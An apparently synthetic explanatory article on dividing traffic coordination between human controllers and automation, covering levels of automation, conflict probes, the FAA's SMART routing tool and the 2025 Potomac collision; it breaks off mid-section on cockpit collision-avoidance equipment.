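# Human controllers or autonomous software: who should coordinate safety-critical traffic

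## Who coordinates traffic, and how the work is split between people and software

Traffic coordination is the work of keeping vehicles apart when they share air, track or road, while still getting them where they are going. In aviation, most of this work is done by controllers, licensed people who watch aircraft on radar and radio instructions to the pilots. The job dates from 1920, when Croydon Airport near London opened the first control tower. Signallers and dispatchers do the equivalent on railways, and on roads drivers mostly do it for themselves. Software now does part of the job in all three, and nearly all of it on some metro lines. Engineers, regulators and controllers disagree about whether it should do more, and where.

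Collisions between airliners are rare, but GAPPAC (2026) places mid-air collision among the three most critical challenges in accident prevention. GAPPAC is a voluntary safety programme within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

### Three layers, one flight

The standard breakdown of the work comes from ICAO's 2003 *ATM Operational Concept Document* (ATM stands for air traffic management). The breakdown has three layers, which differ mainly in how much time is left before two vehicles would meet.

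Hours before a morning flight from Chicago to Boston, the airline files a flight plan. Traffic managers then compare the number of aircraft due into Boston with the number its runways can accept. They adjust routes and schedules over a wide area but do not keep individual aircraft apart. If fog cuts the runways' capacity, they may hold the flight at its gate in Chicago for forty minutes. This planning layer is meant to leave fewer problems for the next one, and it can continue after take-off, especially on long flights.

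The second layer is separation, which works minutes ahead. Over Lake Erie, the Boston flight and another aircraft are heading for the same airspace. En route, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a predicted breach of that minimum is called a conflict. ICAO describes separation as a loop of four steps: a person or software detects the conflict from present positions and predicted paths, works out a solution, sends it to the aircraft, and monitors whether it holds.

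If the loop fails, collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft issues resolution advisories with seconds left, ordering one crew to climb and the other to descend. ICAO keeps this third layer strictly separate from the second, so designers may not count collision-avoidance equipment when they calculate whether their separation arrangements are safe enough. The rule makes sense because otherwise every improvement in collision avoidance would become a reason to relax those arrangements. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, also cautioned that designers must respect the different nature of the layers.

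Independent layers can still interfere with each other. Controllers have their own warning, the conflict alert, which flashes on their screens when two aircraft are dangerously close or about to be. It normally comes well before the pilots' resolution advisory, but in certain kinds of conflict the two arrive almost together. According to Flight International, the controller may then instruct a pilot who is already dealing with an order from the onboard equipment.

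A different party can be responsible for each layer. ICAO uses the word "separator" for whoever is responsible for keeping an aircraft away from a given hazard, and requires everyone to know who that is before separation begins. The separator may differ by hazard, so a pilot may be responsible for avoiding mountains and storms while a controller is responsible for avoiding other aircraft. Either can temporarily hand over the role under agreed conditions. ICAO's concept makes the aircraft's operator the default separator, but a ground service takes the role where safety or the system's design requires it, as is normally the case for airliners in busy airspace.

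Other kinds of traffic divide the layers differently. On a driverless metro, planners write the timetable and software keeps the trains apart. Some drone services rely heavily on the planning layer, where software checks flight plans against each other for conflicts before take-off. A robotaxi's onboard software handles both separation and collision avoidance.

Deciding who coordinates traffic involves two choices that people often treat as one. The first is whether responsibility lies on the ground or in the vehicle, and the second is whether a person or a program exercises it. In the 1990s, for example, American planners discussed "free flight", which would have moved much of the responsibility from controllers to pilots without necessarily giving more of it to software.

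### Levels and functions of automation

The best-known scale for the second choice comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people steer remote vehicles and manipulators under water, and their work gave engineers a scale of ten levels of automation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) brought a ten-level scale of this kind to the controller's work. Paraphrased, it runs:

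| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
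| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The council, which advises the American government on science, meant the levels as qualitative labels, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4.

A single number also can't show that parts of a task are automated to different degrees. Modern radar gathers positions without human effort, yet a controller may make every decision that follows. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A conflict alert, for instance, automates almost all of the analysis and leaves deciding and acting to the controller. It is a decision-support tool, meaning it shows, predicts or recommends while a person decides.

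In 1998, the National Research Council advised using lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertain and risky outcomes. When a computer passes responsibility for an aircraft from one controller to the next, the consequences are easy to predict and the risk is low. Sending a pilot an instruction is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The council's advice is a judgement about design rather than an experimental result.

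Researchers have also questioned how much the scales can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they can't be relied on to predict how a real control room will perform.

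### One conflict, three arrangements

Two airliners, A and B, are cruising at 35,000 feet on crossing tracks. If neither changes course, they will pass 2 nautical miles apart in eight minutes. Having B descend 1,000 feet would keep them safely apart.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, nothing happens until a person decides on that descent or approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the software sends the instruction on its own while a controller watches and can intervene. Under autonomous coordination, the software also decides and acts, but no person follows this pair of aircraft, though staff may supervise the system as a whole. The bottom rows of the table show roughly which of the ten levels each arrangement matches and what happens when attention lapses.

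| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Autonomous coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar and aircraft transmitters | Radar and aircraft transmitters | Radar and aircraft transmitters |
| Analysing it | Software predicts the conflict; the controller checks | Software | Software |
| Deciding | The controller, perhaps from a suggestion | Software, unless the controller cancels | Software |
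| Acting | The controller radios B's pilot, or approves a digital message | Software sends a digital message to B | Software sends a digital message to B |
| Rough level | 1 to 5 | 6 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
| If the person is distracted | The conflict stays unsolved | A wrong instruction stands | Nothing changes |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one on the scale, although it looks small. The software no longer needs the controller's approval to act, and instead goes ahead unless the controller objects.

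The same software can fall on either side of such a line, depending on its settings. *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0*, by Paielli and Bach, describes a NASA research prototype that predicts flight paths about three minutes ahead and passes on any conflicts so that a controller gets a warning. An optional function also tries to work out a manoeuvre for conflicts within about two minutes of a loss of separation. If that output went straight to the cockpit, the controller would be on the loop instead of in it, though the calculation would be the same.

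Some evidence suggests that more automation helps with this narrow task. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared people resolving conflicts by hand, people working interactively with an algorithm, and the algorithm alone, at one, two and three times the traffic levels of the time. The automation brought significant safety benefits, but these were simulations, which include only the failures that their designers thought to add.

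According to the National Research Council, controllers are weak at extrapolating several flight paths through space and time, holding much in working memory, and noticing rare, unexpected events. They are strong at creative problem-solving and at negotiating with pilots and each other. Software that predicts conflicts takes over work that people do badly. A human-on-the-loop arrangement does this too, but it also makes watching for rare software failures the person's main duty, which is another task people do badly.

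### Fallback states

Any system that keeps vehicles apart will sometimes break down, lose its data or meet a situation it wasn't designed for. The condition it then enters is its fallback state. For a train, this is usually a standstill. The train brakes, the trains behind it stop too, and passengers are delayed but safe while staff find the fault. A fire in a tunnel is an exception. The safety of stopping is probably one reason why urban railways have advanced so far through the grades of automation, their scale that ends with trains that need no staff on board.

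An airliner cannot stop in the air because it needs forward speed to stay up, and its fuel is limited, so fallback takes many steps. Traffic managers can halt departures and controllers can increase the spacing between aircraft, but a person or system must keep separating the aircraft already in the air, often with poorer tools, until the last one has landed or left the area. Cars and small drones fall somewhere in between. A car can stop, though a stopped car in a fast lane is a hazard, and a drone can hover or land if there is a clear place beneath it.

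Aviation therefore needs a backup that can take over separating aircraft at once. The obvious choice is a human controller, who can do this only if the traffic is light enough to handle and they have kept up with it. People who monitor a process instead of running it tend to lose awareness and skill (the out-of-the-loop problem). The limit on traffic is easy to overlook. If an airspace can hold three times today's traffic only because software separates the aircraft, the controller is no longer a backup, even if they are still officially designated as one.

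The other candidate is more software. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts* calls for several independent and redundant systems. It describes one design, the Automated Airspace Concept, with two levels of protection against conflicts and one against collisions. The first level handles conflicts from about 30 minutes to 2 minutes before aircraft would lose separation. Redundancy is attractive because small probabilities multiply. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in a million.

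That figure holds only if the failures are independent. A shared power cable or the same programming error in both systems would make it wrong. The National Research Council describes a real case in which a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power to the radar facility that handles approaches to New York's airports. The council thought no analyst would have predicted that.

### Measuring safety, and the rule of three

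Comparisons between people and software usually start from accident rates per flight, hour or mile, and the choice of unit matters more than it seems to. A vehicle that has one accident per million hours has one per 500 million miles if it travels at 500 miles an hour, but one per 25 million miles at 25 miles an hour, which looks twenty times worse. For airliners, much of the danger is in take-off and landing, so a rate per mile also makes long flights look safer than short ones.

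Because accidents are so rare, safety staff also count losses of separation, in which vehicles came closer than the minimum distance, and near misses, in which they came close enough to alarm someone. These events are far more frequent, so trends show up sooner, but they are weaker evidence. Two aircraft that pass 4.8 nautical miles apart on diverging courses have lost separation but were in no danger, and a regulator can change the count by changing the minimum, without affecting the risk. The number of near misses depends on who reports them and on what counts as near. Safety staff can use these figures to track whether one system is getting better or worse under constant rules, but the figures are a poor basis for comparing an airline network with a fleet of robotaxis.

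How much can a clean accident record prove? Assume that accidents happen at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time, so $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$, and

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a system averages fewer than one accident per 10 million hours, its operator needs about 30 million hours without an accident, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years to log those hours. If one accident occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

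The test can also fail systems that are safer than the target. Suppose new software is twice as safe as the target, averaging one accident in 20 million hours. Its chance of completing 30 million hours without an accident is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, so it would fail about 78% of the time. The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, an update that changes how the software separates vehicles resets the count to zero, unless someone can show that the old hours still apply.

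Engineers can instead calculate a system's failure rate from its parts. In a fault tree, they start from the event they fear and work backwards to its possible causes. In the National Research Council's example, the radar function fails if the antennas, the computers, the displays or the controller's attention to the displays fails, and the computers fail only if both the main one and the backup do. Engineers then assign a probability to each branch and calculate the reliability of the whole, which might be 0.997. The council advised extreme caution with such figures because they are averages with wide margins of uncertainty, they leave out whatever nobody foresaw, and the two components hardest to quantify are the human and the software.

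The council had more faith in a different use of the same trees. In a 1981 study of nuclear safety, Hall and colleagues did not know the true rates of human error, so they repeated the calculation with higher and lower rates. This showed where human error made a big difference and where it hardly mattered, but not how safe the plant was.

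## American air traffic control: computers that advise controllers

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, planned to have software keep en route aircraft apart. The plan followed a 1981 strike, after which President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. The software never took over, and controllers still decide how to keep airliners apart. But computers now predict many of the conflicts for them, and since September 2026 an AI system has been recommending routes to the people who plan the traffic.

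### AERA and the Advanced Automation System

The FAA planned to introduce AERA (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control) in three stages. First, software would project flight paths and warn controllers of conflicts well in advance. In the second stage, it would also propose solutions for the controller to choose from. In the third, it would choose a solution itself and issue the clearance, which is the permission a pilot needs before changing route or altitude, while the controller supervised and dealt with exceptions. The FAA hoped that each controller could then handle more aircraft.

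In a 1981 study for the FAA, RAND Corporation analysts compared the plan with alternatives. They thought it would leave controllers accountable for a process they no longer took part in, and they preferred a design in which the controller stays in charge and hands particular tasks to the software.

AERA needed new computers and screens, which the FAA planned to get from its Advanced Automation System project. In 1983 the agency expected the project to cost $2.5 billion. IBM won the main contract in 1988. By 1994 the estimate had tripled to $7.6 billion and important parts were about eight years behind schedule. The FAA then cancelled several of those parts, including the one that would have run AERA's software, and scaled much of the rest back to a simpler replacement for the controllers' displays. It had spent about $2.6 billion, and by later estimates more than half of that went to work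 that could not be used.

The project was cancelled for reasons that had little to do with separating aircraft. The FAA had asked for a system that would be out of service for no more than about three seconds a year. The agency and its controllers kept revising what the new screens should do, and an electronic version of the paper strips on which controllers note each flight's details took a great deal of effort. The design work had assumed that the FAA would merge its radar facilities into fewer, larger ones, but the agency later dropped that plan. IBM underestimated how much software it would have to write and test, and the FAA was slow to notice. The cancellation is weak evidence against automated separation, because the project collapsed before anyone had tried AERA's last stage on live traffic.

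### Free flight

The next proposal was to move work from controllers to flight crews. In 1995 a task force of RTCA, a body in which the FAA and the aviation industry work out technical standards, set out a plan for "free flight". Crews would choose their own path and speed as they flew. Controllers would restrict them only for specific reasons, such as keeping two aircraft apart or preventing too many from arriving at one airport.

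The planners defined a small protected zone around each aircraft, inside a larger alert zone. If two alert zones touched, someone had to act to keep the protected zones from touching. In the more ambitious versions of the plan, a pilot usually did this, using a cockpit display of the surrounding traffic.

Airlines liked the prospect of flying with the best winds instead of along fixed routes. Another argument was based on the number of possible conflicts. Among $n$ aircraft, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs might conflict, which is 190 pairs for 20 aircraft and 780 for 40. With 40 aircraft, a controller has to consider all 780 pairs, while each crew need only consider the 39 other aircraft.

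But two crews who solve the same conflict separately may choose manoeuvres that cancel out, so they need shared rules or a reliable way to agree. Fixed routes also help controllers see easily where aircraft will cross. Without them, a controller who had been watching passively would have to step into the conflicts that crews had failed to solve, with little time and an unfamiliar pattern of traffic. Every aircraft would also need the equipment. The FAA never moved routine separation to pilots. It kept the name "Free Flight" for a programme, Free Flight Phase 1, which from 1998 delivered new tools to controllers and traffic managers on the ground.

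### How a conflict probe works

One of those tools, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), is a conflict probe, meaning software that searches predicted flight paths for breaches of separation up to about 20 minutes ahead. A conflict alert covers only the last couple of minutes. MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the FAA, developed URET from the research for AERA's first stage, and controllers in Indianapolis and Memphis tried it in the 1990s. The FAA extended it to the other en route centres of the contiguous United States during the 2000s and later built the same function into the centres' main computer system.

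The probe first builds a trajectory for each flight, a list of predicted positions, altitudes and times. It takes the route from the flight plan, adds the climb and descent rates typical of that type of aircraft, and corrects for forecast winds. As radar reports come in, it checks whether the aircraft has drifted too far from its predicted position and, if so, rebuilds the trajectory from the new position.

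It then discards pairs that cannot meet, such as two flights at well-separated altitudes, and calculates how close each remaining pair will come. Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet are each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. The eastbound one is 80 miles from the crossing point and the northbound one is 76 miles from it. With the crossing point as the origin, the first aircraft's position relative to the second is $\mathbf r = (-80, 76)$ and its relative velocity is $\mathbf v = (8, -8)$. They are closest at

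$$t = -\frac{\mathbf r \cdot \mathbf v}{|\mathbf v|^2} = \frac{1248}{128} = 9.75 \text{ minutes}.$$

By then the relative position is $(-2, -2)$, so the aircraft are $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, nautical miles apart. That is less than 5, and their altitudes are the same, so the probe flags a conflict on the controller's display. Real aircraft turn, climb and change speed, so the software repeats this check for each segment of their trajectories.

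The accuracy of the prediction depends on the forecast. If a tailwind pushes the northbound aircraft along 20 knots faster than predicted, the two aircraft will pass about 5.1 miles apart, which is not a conflict. Over 20 minutes, the same error would put an aircraft nearly 7 miles from its predicted position, which is more than the separation minimum. URET therefore allowed for a margin around each trajectory, which had to be wide enough to catch conflicts without producing too many nuisance alerts. It marked pairs red if their central predictions came too close and yellow if they might come too close should one of them stray.

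The controller could then test a change with a trial plan, entering a new altitude or route for one aircraft so that the probe could check it against all the other trajectories before anyone spoke to the pilot. The tool was named for this use, because pilots often ask for a more direct route and the controller needs to know whether it is clear. URET did not choose solutions. It also had no record of instructions that a controller gave by radio and did not type in, so its predictions could be wrong when the controller was busy. Software that issued every clearance itself would have a record of each one, but its predictions could still be wrong if a pilot did not comply.

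Another tool from the same period, the Traffic Management Advisor, calculates when each arriving flight should cross a given point on its way to a busy airport. The controller sees how many minutes a flight needs to be delayed and decides how to delay it.

### What the safety record covers

Controllers and their advisory software have a very good safety record. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. That month, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March 2026, an airliner hit a fire engine on a runway at LaGuardia in New York, killing two.

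The quiet period included well over 100 million airline flights. By the rule of three, 100 million flights without such a crash would give an upper bound of about one crash per 33 million flights. That overstates what the period proves, because the formula assumes a test period fixed in advance, and this one begins just after one disaster and ends just before another. The total also includes crashes caused by problems such as engine failure and icing, so most of the crashes that didn't happen would have had nothing to do with traffic control.

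Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it shouldn't be, are much more common. The FAA has been recording around 1,700 a year, most of them harmless. It counted 23 of the most serious kind in fiscal year 2023, up from 16 the year before. Pilots' mistakes cause more incursions than controllers' mistakes do, so the total reflects the performance of everyone operating at the airport, not just the controllers.

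The number of recorded losses of separation can depend heavily on how they are counted. Reported errors by controllers rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The Transportation Department's inspector general could not establish how much of the increase was due to worse performance and how much to better reporting, because the FAA had just introduced a scheme that encouraged controllers to report their own mistakes. Automatic detection has since changed the count again.

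These numbers do not compare people with software. The controllers already had conflict probes and conflict alerts, and the pilots had collision-avoidance equipment. Software did not separate aircraft in any comparable American airspace, so the record sets a standard that an automated system would have to meet but does not show whether one could. It also does not show how many accidents the existing tools prevented, because a conflict that a controller resolves ten minutes early does not appear in the accident statistics.

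### Too few controllers

The system also depends on having enough controllers. In its May workforce plan, the FAA (2026) set a target of 12,563 fully certified controllers. In April it had about 11,000, spread over more than 300 facilities, or about 12% too few. An earlier target, which the agency set with the controllers' union, was above 14,000, and by that measure the FAA is thousands of controllers short.

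Another 4,000 people were in training, about 1,000 of whom had already been fully certified at one facility and were learning the traffic at another. A new recruit can take more than two years to become certified. The FAA plans to hire 2,200 controllers in fiscal year 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028, and it expects simulators to shorten training by up to 27%. Some recruits will fail and some working controllers will retire, so the number of certified controllers won't rise by the number hired.

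When there are too few controllers, the FAA can reduce traffic. In November 2025, during a government shutdown in which controllers worked without pay, the FAA (2025) announced a temporary 10% cut in flights at 40 busy airports. Planning fewer flights leaves controllers with fewer aircraft to keep apart, but it disrupts passengers' travel.

### SMART

The FAA's newest tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), also belongs to the planning layer. Early in 2026, Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence, a smaller Boston firm, were working on the idea. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that two of the three companies said SMART would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions. On 22 June the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, which already sold similar software to airlines, for a 12-year contract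 worth about $875 million.

The contract covers two systems, which the FAA describes in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Flow Management Data and Services will replace the ageing software that traffic managers use at the FAA's Command Center in Virginia. SMART, an addition to that system, draws on around 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather forecasts, airport capacity, closed airspace and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts how much traffic each area will have and how much the area can handle, and recommends different routes or departure times where the two don't match. According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots.

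When the FAA says that SMART finds "conflicts", as it often does, it mostly means clashes in the schedule. If 50 flights are due to cross an area in a period when it can take 40, SMART might suggest moving some of them. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told CBS News in *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* that the software could spot such a problem 45 days ahead and shift flights by five, seven or ten minutes. Controllers are still responsible for keeping the remaining 40 apart, according to the FAA's fact sheet on the tool, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

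AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center, which sends them to individual control facilities. Local managers there accept or reject the recommendations. Airlines can then decline a new route.

SMART began operating on 21 September 2026 for Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, three airports in the Washington area. The same day, a circuit failed at the Philadelphia facility that handles Newark's traffic. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that technicians tried the backup line and found that a construction crew had cut it. The outage delayed flights across the Northeast. SMART had no part in the failure, which closely resembled the severing of a New York power cable that the National Research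 Council described in 1998.

In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November to all 22 en route centres. By then, AVweb reported, the agency said SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, which saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The savings total about 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons over 50 days. SMART contributed to fewer than four reroutes a day, in a country that handles more than 40,000 flights a day. The benefit so far is small, partly because SMART covered a limited area. The averages depend on an estimate of what each flight would otherwise have done, and they leave out any delay that rerouted aircraft caused to others.

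Individual examples are more impressive but harder to check. The FAA cited a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. The Transportation Department told The Dallas Morning News about a cargo flight between the same cities that arrived 12 minutes early, without giving its date or operator (*New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*). Delta provided the most useful figures. It said that 29 of its flights took SMART's routes around weather at Atlanta on 4 November, and that FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, according to AJC's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

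Three days after the national expansion, a communications failure stopped departures across the country for about five hours. *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, from Boston 25 News, reports that Duffy blamed a project to replace old copper wires, which he said had flooded the network with data. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), from CBS News, cites sources who said a network update had led to a reboot and a crash. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. These accounts are consistent, though they come from the agency, its political head and unnamed sources.

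### The dispute over the launch

Duffy has rejected replacing controllers with AI. Asked whether it would manage the airspace, he told CBS News, "hell no, that's not gonna happen." He has described the software inconsistently. In October he called it essentially "dumb AI", according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, but he told The Dallas Morning News in a statement that it "uses super intelligence".

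FAA head Bryan Bedford defends SMART mainly as a way to manage schedules. He told a Senate hearing that the present method is "chaotic" and that the agency should not let airlines schedule flights however they want. Managing schedules goes further than giving controllers better information, because it would give the government more say over when airlines fly. Airlines for America, the large carriers' trade association, nevertheless praised the project.

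"The machine never makes a decision," Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* He said that SMART is for traffic managers and does not automate air traffic control. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, has neither endorsed nor opposed SMART. NATCA said that it took no part in the tool's design, testing or introduction and so could not speak to its effect on controllers.

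On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" and called for it to suspend the tool. A conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, but he still helped lead a letter of 9 October asking for a pause. In the letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers said that some frontline staff had heard of SMART only days before the launch or not at all. They asked for the safety assessment, the training records and the criteria for a 90-day evaluation. They understood that this evaluation would come before any national expansion, but the FAA expanded SMART on day 50.

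Officials say that testing and staff training came before the rollout. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had still received no substantive proof of validation, and raised reports of retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Their earlier warning, made when they requested an audit in October, that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" was a weaker objection, because that fault is usually associated with generative AI. A predictive model can still be badly wrong, for instance in weather unlike any in its training data. The letter of 9 October addressed that risk better by requesting test results under severe weather and degraded data.

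### Who decides when software only recommends

Buckendorf's claim is formally true. SMART sends nothing to a cockpit, people review each recommendation, and Atlanta's facilities rejected some. The tool is at about level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests and the person chooses. Conditions also make it easier for traffic managers to exercise real choice, because they often have many minutes or hours to consider a reroute, and a poor one will usually waste fuel and time without bringing aircraft too close together. European researchers have gone much further with systems such as ARGOS, which is meant to take over some of the controller's own decisions.

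An acceptance rate can't show whether people exercise the choice. Suppose that 8 of the 58 recommendations in Atlanta were bad. Reviewers who caught all eight would accept 50. Reviewers who rejected eight at random would also accept 50, but on average they would catch only about one of the bad ones. To tell the two apart, the FAA would need to log the reason for every rejection and track what happened to the flights, or test its staff with deliberately poor advice in a simulator. The lawmakers asked in October whether it recorded such decisions. They also cited a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that over-reliance on automated advice affects experts as well as beginners and that training does not reliably prevent it.

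Some advice is also easier to check than other advice. When a conflict probe flags two aircraft, the controller can look at both on the radar and judge whether their paths cross. Nobody can work through 200 data streams to confirm that a route is the best one for the country's traffic. A reviewer can reject a route that runs into a storm or a crowded area, but will have trouble noticing that SMART left out a better option. The software therefore largely determines which options people consider, even though they can veto its suggestions.

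In AVweb's account, local managers accept a reroute, and the controller who has to handle the extra aircraft may have had no say. The lawmakers asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after their managers had accepted it. Controllers keep the authority to separate the aircraft they are handling. But the FAA also wants SMART to increase the capacity of the airspace, and if that works, planners will send more flights through areas that are quiet today. A controller who finds the sector too full can still refuse more traffic, but other aircraft will already be on the way.

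## The Washington and LaGuardia collisions: controllers with automatic alerts

Controllers can refuse traffic or ask for help, but only if they notice in time that they need to. On the evening of 29 January 2025, a controller at Reagan National Airport in Washington considered asking for a second person to share his work but decided he could manage without one. Ten to fifteen minutes later, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. Software had warned both the controller and the airliner's pilots. Before the LaGuardia runway collision of March 2026, the software in the tower gave no alert.

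The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has published a final report on the Washington collision but only preliminary findings on the LaGuardia one. Conclusions about Washington are therefore much firmer.

### The last two minutes over the Potomac

The airliner, a regional jet from Wichita with 64 people on board, was approaching from the south. The helicopter, a Black Hawk with a crew of three, was following the river at low altitude while an instructor evaluated its pilot on flying with night-vision goggles.

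According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), one controller was handling airplanes landing and taking off as well as helicopters crossing the area, two jobs that the tower can split between two people. He spoke to the two groups on separate radio frequencies, so both crews could hear him but not each other.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy, the board's chair, told Congress that the tower had enough people on duty to fill both positions. So although the tower was below its staffing target, the shortage of controllers doesn't explain why the positions were combined. The supervisor saw no need to split them and told investigators that there had been only one helicopter at a time, but the controller had five on his frequency about 90 seconds before the collision.

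Over the last 20 minutes, the controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" with 10, but then a helicopter left. He said he would have asked for a second controller if two more aircraft had arrived. The total later rose to 12, and in the final two minutes he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds.

He had asked the airliner to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1 to make room for departures. The crew had to leave the straight approach, swing out to the east and turn back across the river, over the helicopter's route.

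About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33, but because of poor reception they did not hear the word "circling". The instructor replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for staying clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller agreed. But the airliner was still 6.5 nautical miles away in the dark, one of five airplanes approaching from the south, and the instructor was probably looking at a different one. The controller meant to tell the airliner's crew about the helicopter too, but never did.

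The conflict alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before impact, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds later he asked the army crew whether they could see the jet, and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved it and turned to another airplane. The airliner's pilots pulled up about one second before the collision, 278 feet above sea level.

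When a controller sees two aircraft dangerously close together, the FAA's rules call instead for a safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an order such as "climb" or "turn left", followed by "immediately". A crew can obey such an order without first finding the other aircraft. The board concluded that a standard safety alert to either crew could have prevented the collision.

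Homendy gave a plausible reason why the controller asked a question instead of issuing a safety alert. An alert requires the controller to work out a bearing, a distance and an escape manoeuvre, and he had little attention to spare. He also expected the helicopter to keep clear, because pilots who said they could see the traffic normally did. An assistant controller was supposed to help watch for conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

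### A route 75 feet below an approach

The board's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's failures, not the controller's. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it regularly or act on recommendations and data that pointed to the danger. The board then criticises the whole air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots' eyesight to keep traffic moving. The other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation, the tower team's loss of awareness under a high workload, and the Army's failure to ensure its pilots understood altimeter errors.

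The route allowed helicopters to fly at up to 200 feet along the river's east bank. An airliner on the normal glide path to runway 33 would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter at that height, and closer if the helicopter was further out over the water. The permitted errors in a Black Hawk's altimeter system can add up to more than 100 feet. The helicopter's crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet too low and believed they were below the limit. The two aircraft could therefore be at the same height even when both aircraft's instruments were within tolerance.

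The NTSB found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route had also exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the limit would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that.

The data contained plenty of warning. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a pass at 400 feet could be within the rules. A safety office that counted only losses of separation could have missed many of these close passes.

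Eyesight is a weak safeguard for reasons that training can't remove. An aircraft on a collision course stays at nearly the same point in a pilot's view, so there is little movement to attract attention. In one model cited by the board, the chance of spotting another aircraft stays below 85% until 12 seconds before impact, even in daylight at a closing speed of 120 knots. These two aircraft were closing at about 200 knots at night, with the lights of the city behind them.

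### What the cockpit equipment did

The airliner carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which is standard on airliners. It announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. This alert, called a traffic advisory, prompts pilots to look for another aircraft. Airlines train crews not to manoeuvre on it alone.

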